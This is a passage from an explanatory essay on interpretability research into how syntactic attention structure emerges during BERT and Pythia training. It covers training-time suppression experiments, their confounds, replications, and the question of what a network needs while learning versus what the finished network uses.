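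This led Chen and colleagues to try suppressing the structure only at the start of training. When they removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, UAS jumped earlier and higher than in ordinary training. The loss at step 100,000 was also slightly lower, at 1.75 instead of 1.77, but this advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. They had chosen 3,000 steps from several options because it gave the lowest loss at step 100,000, so selection may explain part of the advantage at that step.

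Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump in UAS, and with long enough suppression the jump did not occur even after the penalty was removed. Networks did worst on loss, GLUE and BLiMP when the penalty was removed during the alternative transition, at around step 6,000.

These results require a more limited hypothesis, in which attention between related words helps with grammar, but too much of it, or too much too early, interferes with other things the network needs to learn. Observing ordinary training would not have revealed this competition, because the structure, the drop in loss and the improvement in grammar all appear at nearly the same time.

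### What else the penalty changes

Intervening on a measured quantity can also change other things that the measure captures. Many syntactically related words are neighbours, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words, even when that attention has nothing to do with syntax. The suppressed networks attended less to nearby words, so their poor grammar could come from a general loss of local context. A good control would penalize attention between unrelated words that are equally far apart. If grammatical accuracy fell as much under this control, the original result would be weak evidence about syntax.

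The penalty applies to the strongest link between two related words in any head, whether that head handles one relation or all of them, so it also doesn't target specialization. The experiment supports the claim that direct attention between related words helps with grammar, but it doesn't show that BERT needs a separate head for each relation.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty might affect something entangled with the structure. They reply that it targets syntax closely, and that grammatical ability rose after UAS did even when they changed the timing of the rise in UAS. This is good evidence against a cause that develops on its own schedule, but weaker evidence that the cause isn't attention to nearby words, which the penalty would also shift.

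### Replications in other models

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, repeated both the observation and the intervention in models that read from left to right. In Pythia models, UAS jumped at about 512 million training tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose immediately afterwards. The order was less clear in small models built like GPT-2, where some grammatical ability came before the structure. Their BLiMP accuracy was already rising at 4 million tokens, paused at around 32 to 64 million, when UAS jumped, and then rose again.

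Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer models with the penalty at two strengths. After the point where UAS would normally have jumped, BLiMP accuracy was highest without the penalty and lowest with the stronger one. Because this graded effect appeared in a different kind of model, the original result is less likely to have been peculiar to BERT or to three runs. The penalty was of the same kind, so the experiment doesn't address the problem of nearby words.

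Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in how well language models predict human reading times. This ability normally peaks at about the time the specialized heads appear, then declines. Models trained with the syntactic penalty usually ended up predicting reading times better than ordinary models did, so the penalty affected more than grammar. Aoyama and Wilcox caution that the penalty may not have suppressed everything that normally changes at that stage.

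Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, examined why the structure appears suddenly. They trained a small BERT on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences, with five seeds per size. UAS was low for small datasets and rose sharply over a narrow range of sizes. With 5,000 sequences, the networks overfitted early and never had the drop in loss.

They also analyzed a simplified attention model in which heads must find one informative token among several uninformative ones. In a limiting case, the amount of data and the training time that heads need to specialize both depend on the curvature of the loss at the starting point. A sudden onset during training may thus partly reflect how much data the network has seen. Heads in this model could also come to differ just by fitting noise, without learning any useful feature. Catteau and colleagues studied how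 the structure forms but did not test grammatical ability, so their results don't establish what the structure does.

### Needed for learning or used at the end

Saphra's essay takes its title from an African bird whose eggs have individual markings. Naturalists first assumed that the markings were camouflage. A rival explanation was that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those the cuckoo finch lays in its nest. Some of the best evidence for the second explanation comes from other species that spread to islands without such parasites and, over generations, lost the elaborate markings on their eggs. Biologists could see what the markings depended on because a condition had changed during evolution, much as Chen and colleagues changed a condition during training.

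Saphra had earlier warned that removing a vestigial structure can disrupt a trained network. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* adds that removing a structure may do no harm even though the network needed it during training to reach its final solution, just as webbing for gliding may have to evolve before wings can.

Suppressing syntactic attention during training avoids both errors if the question is what the network needs to learn, but it can't show what the finished network uses. If syntactic attention only helped the network develop some later mechanism, suppressing it from the start would still impair grammar. The single-class neurons that Saphra described in image classifiers may be an example, since Chen and colleagues cite later work which found that networks need them only briefly, early in training.

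When Aoyama and Wilcox removed single heads from trained models, the effect on reading-time predictions had no reliable relation to how syntactic the head was. But suppressing the measured structure during training did change those predictions.

This kind of replacement does occur when models learn grammar. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia models match a verb to its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". A model with a billion weights did this with 99% accuracy by step 2,000 of 143,000. At that stage, two attention heads carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By the end of training, a third head had replaced them, and the circuit had shrunk so that this head and 18 neurons accounted for most of the behaviour.

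UAS could miss a change like this. It is calculated from whichever heads score best at each checkpoint, so it can stay level while one head replaces another. It also averages over all types of relation, whereas *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that the attention changes accompanying delayed grammatical generalization are concentrated in a few heads, which differ between grammatical phenomena. To test whether BERT still depends on syntactic attention after learning grammar, researchers could introduce the penalty only after BLiMP accuracy has levelled off and track individual heads as the network adapts. If accuracy fell at first but recovered with the penalty still in place, the network would have used the structure without needing it.
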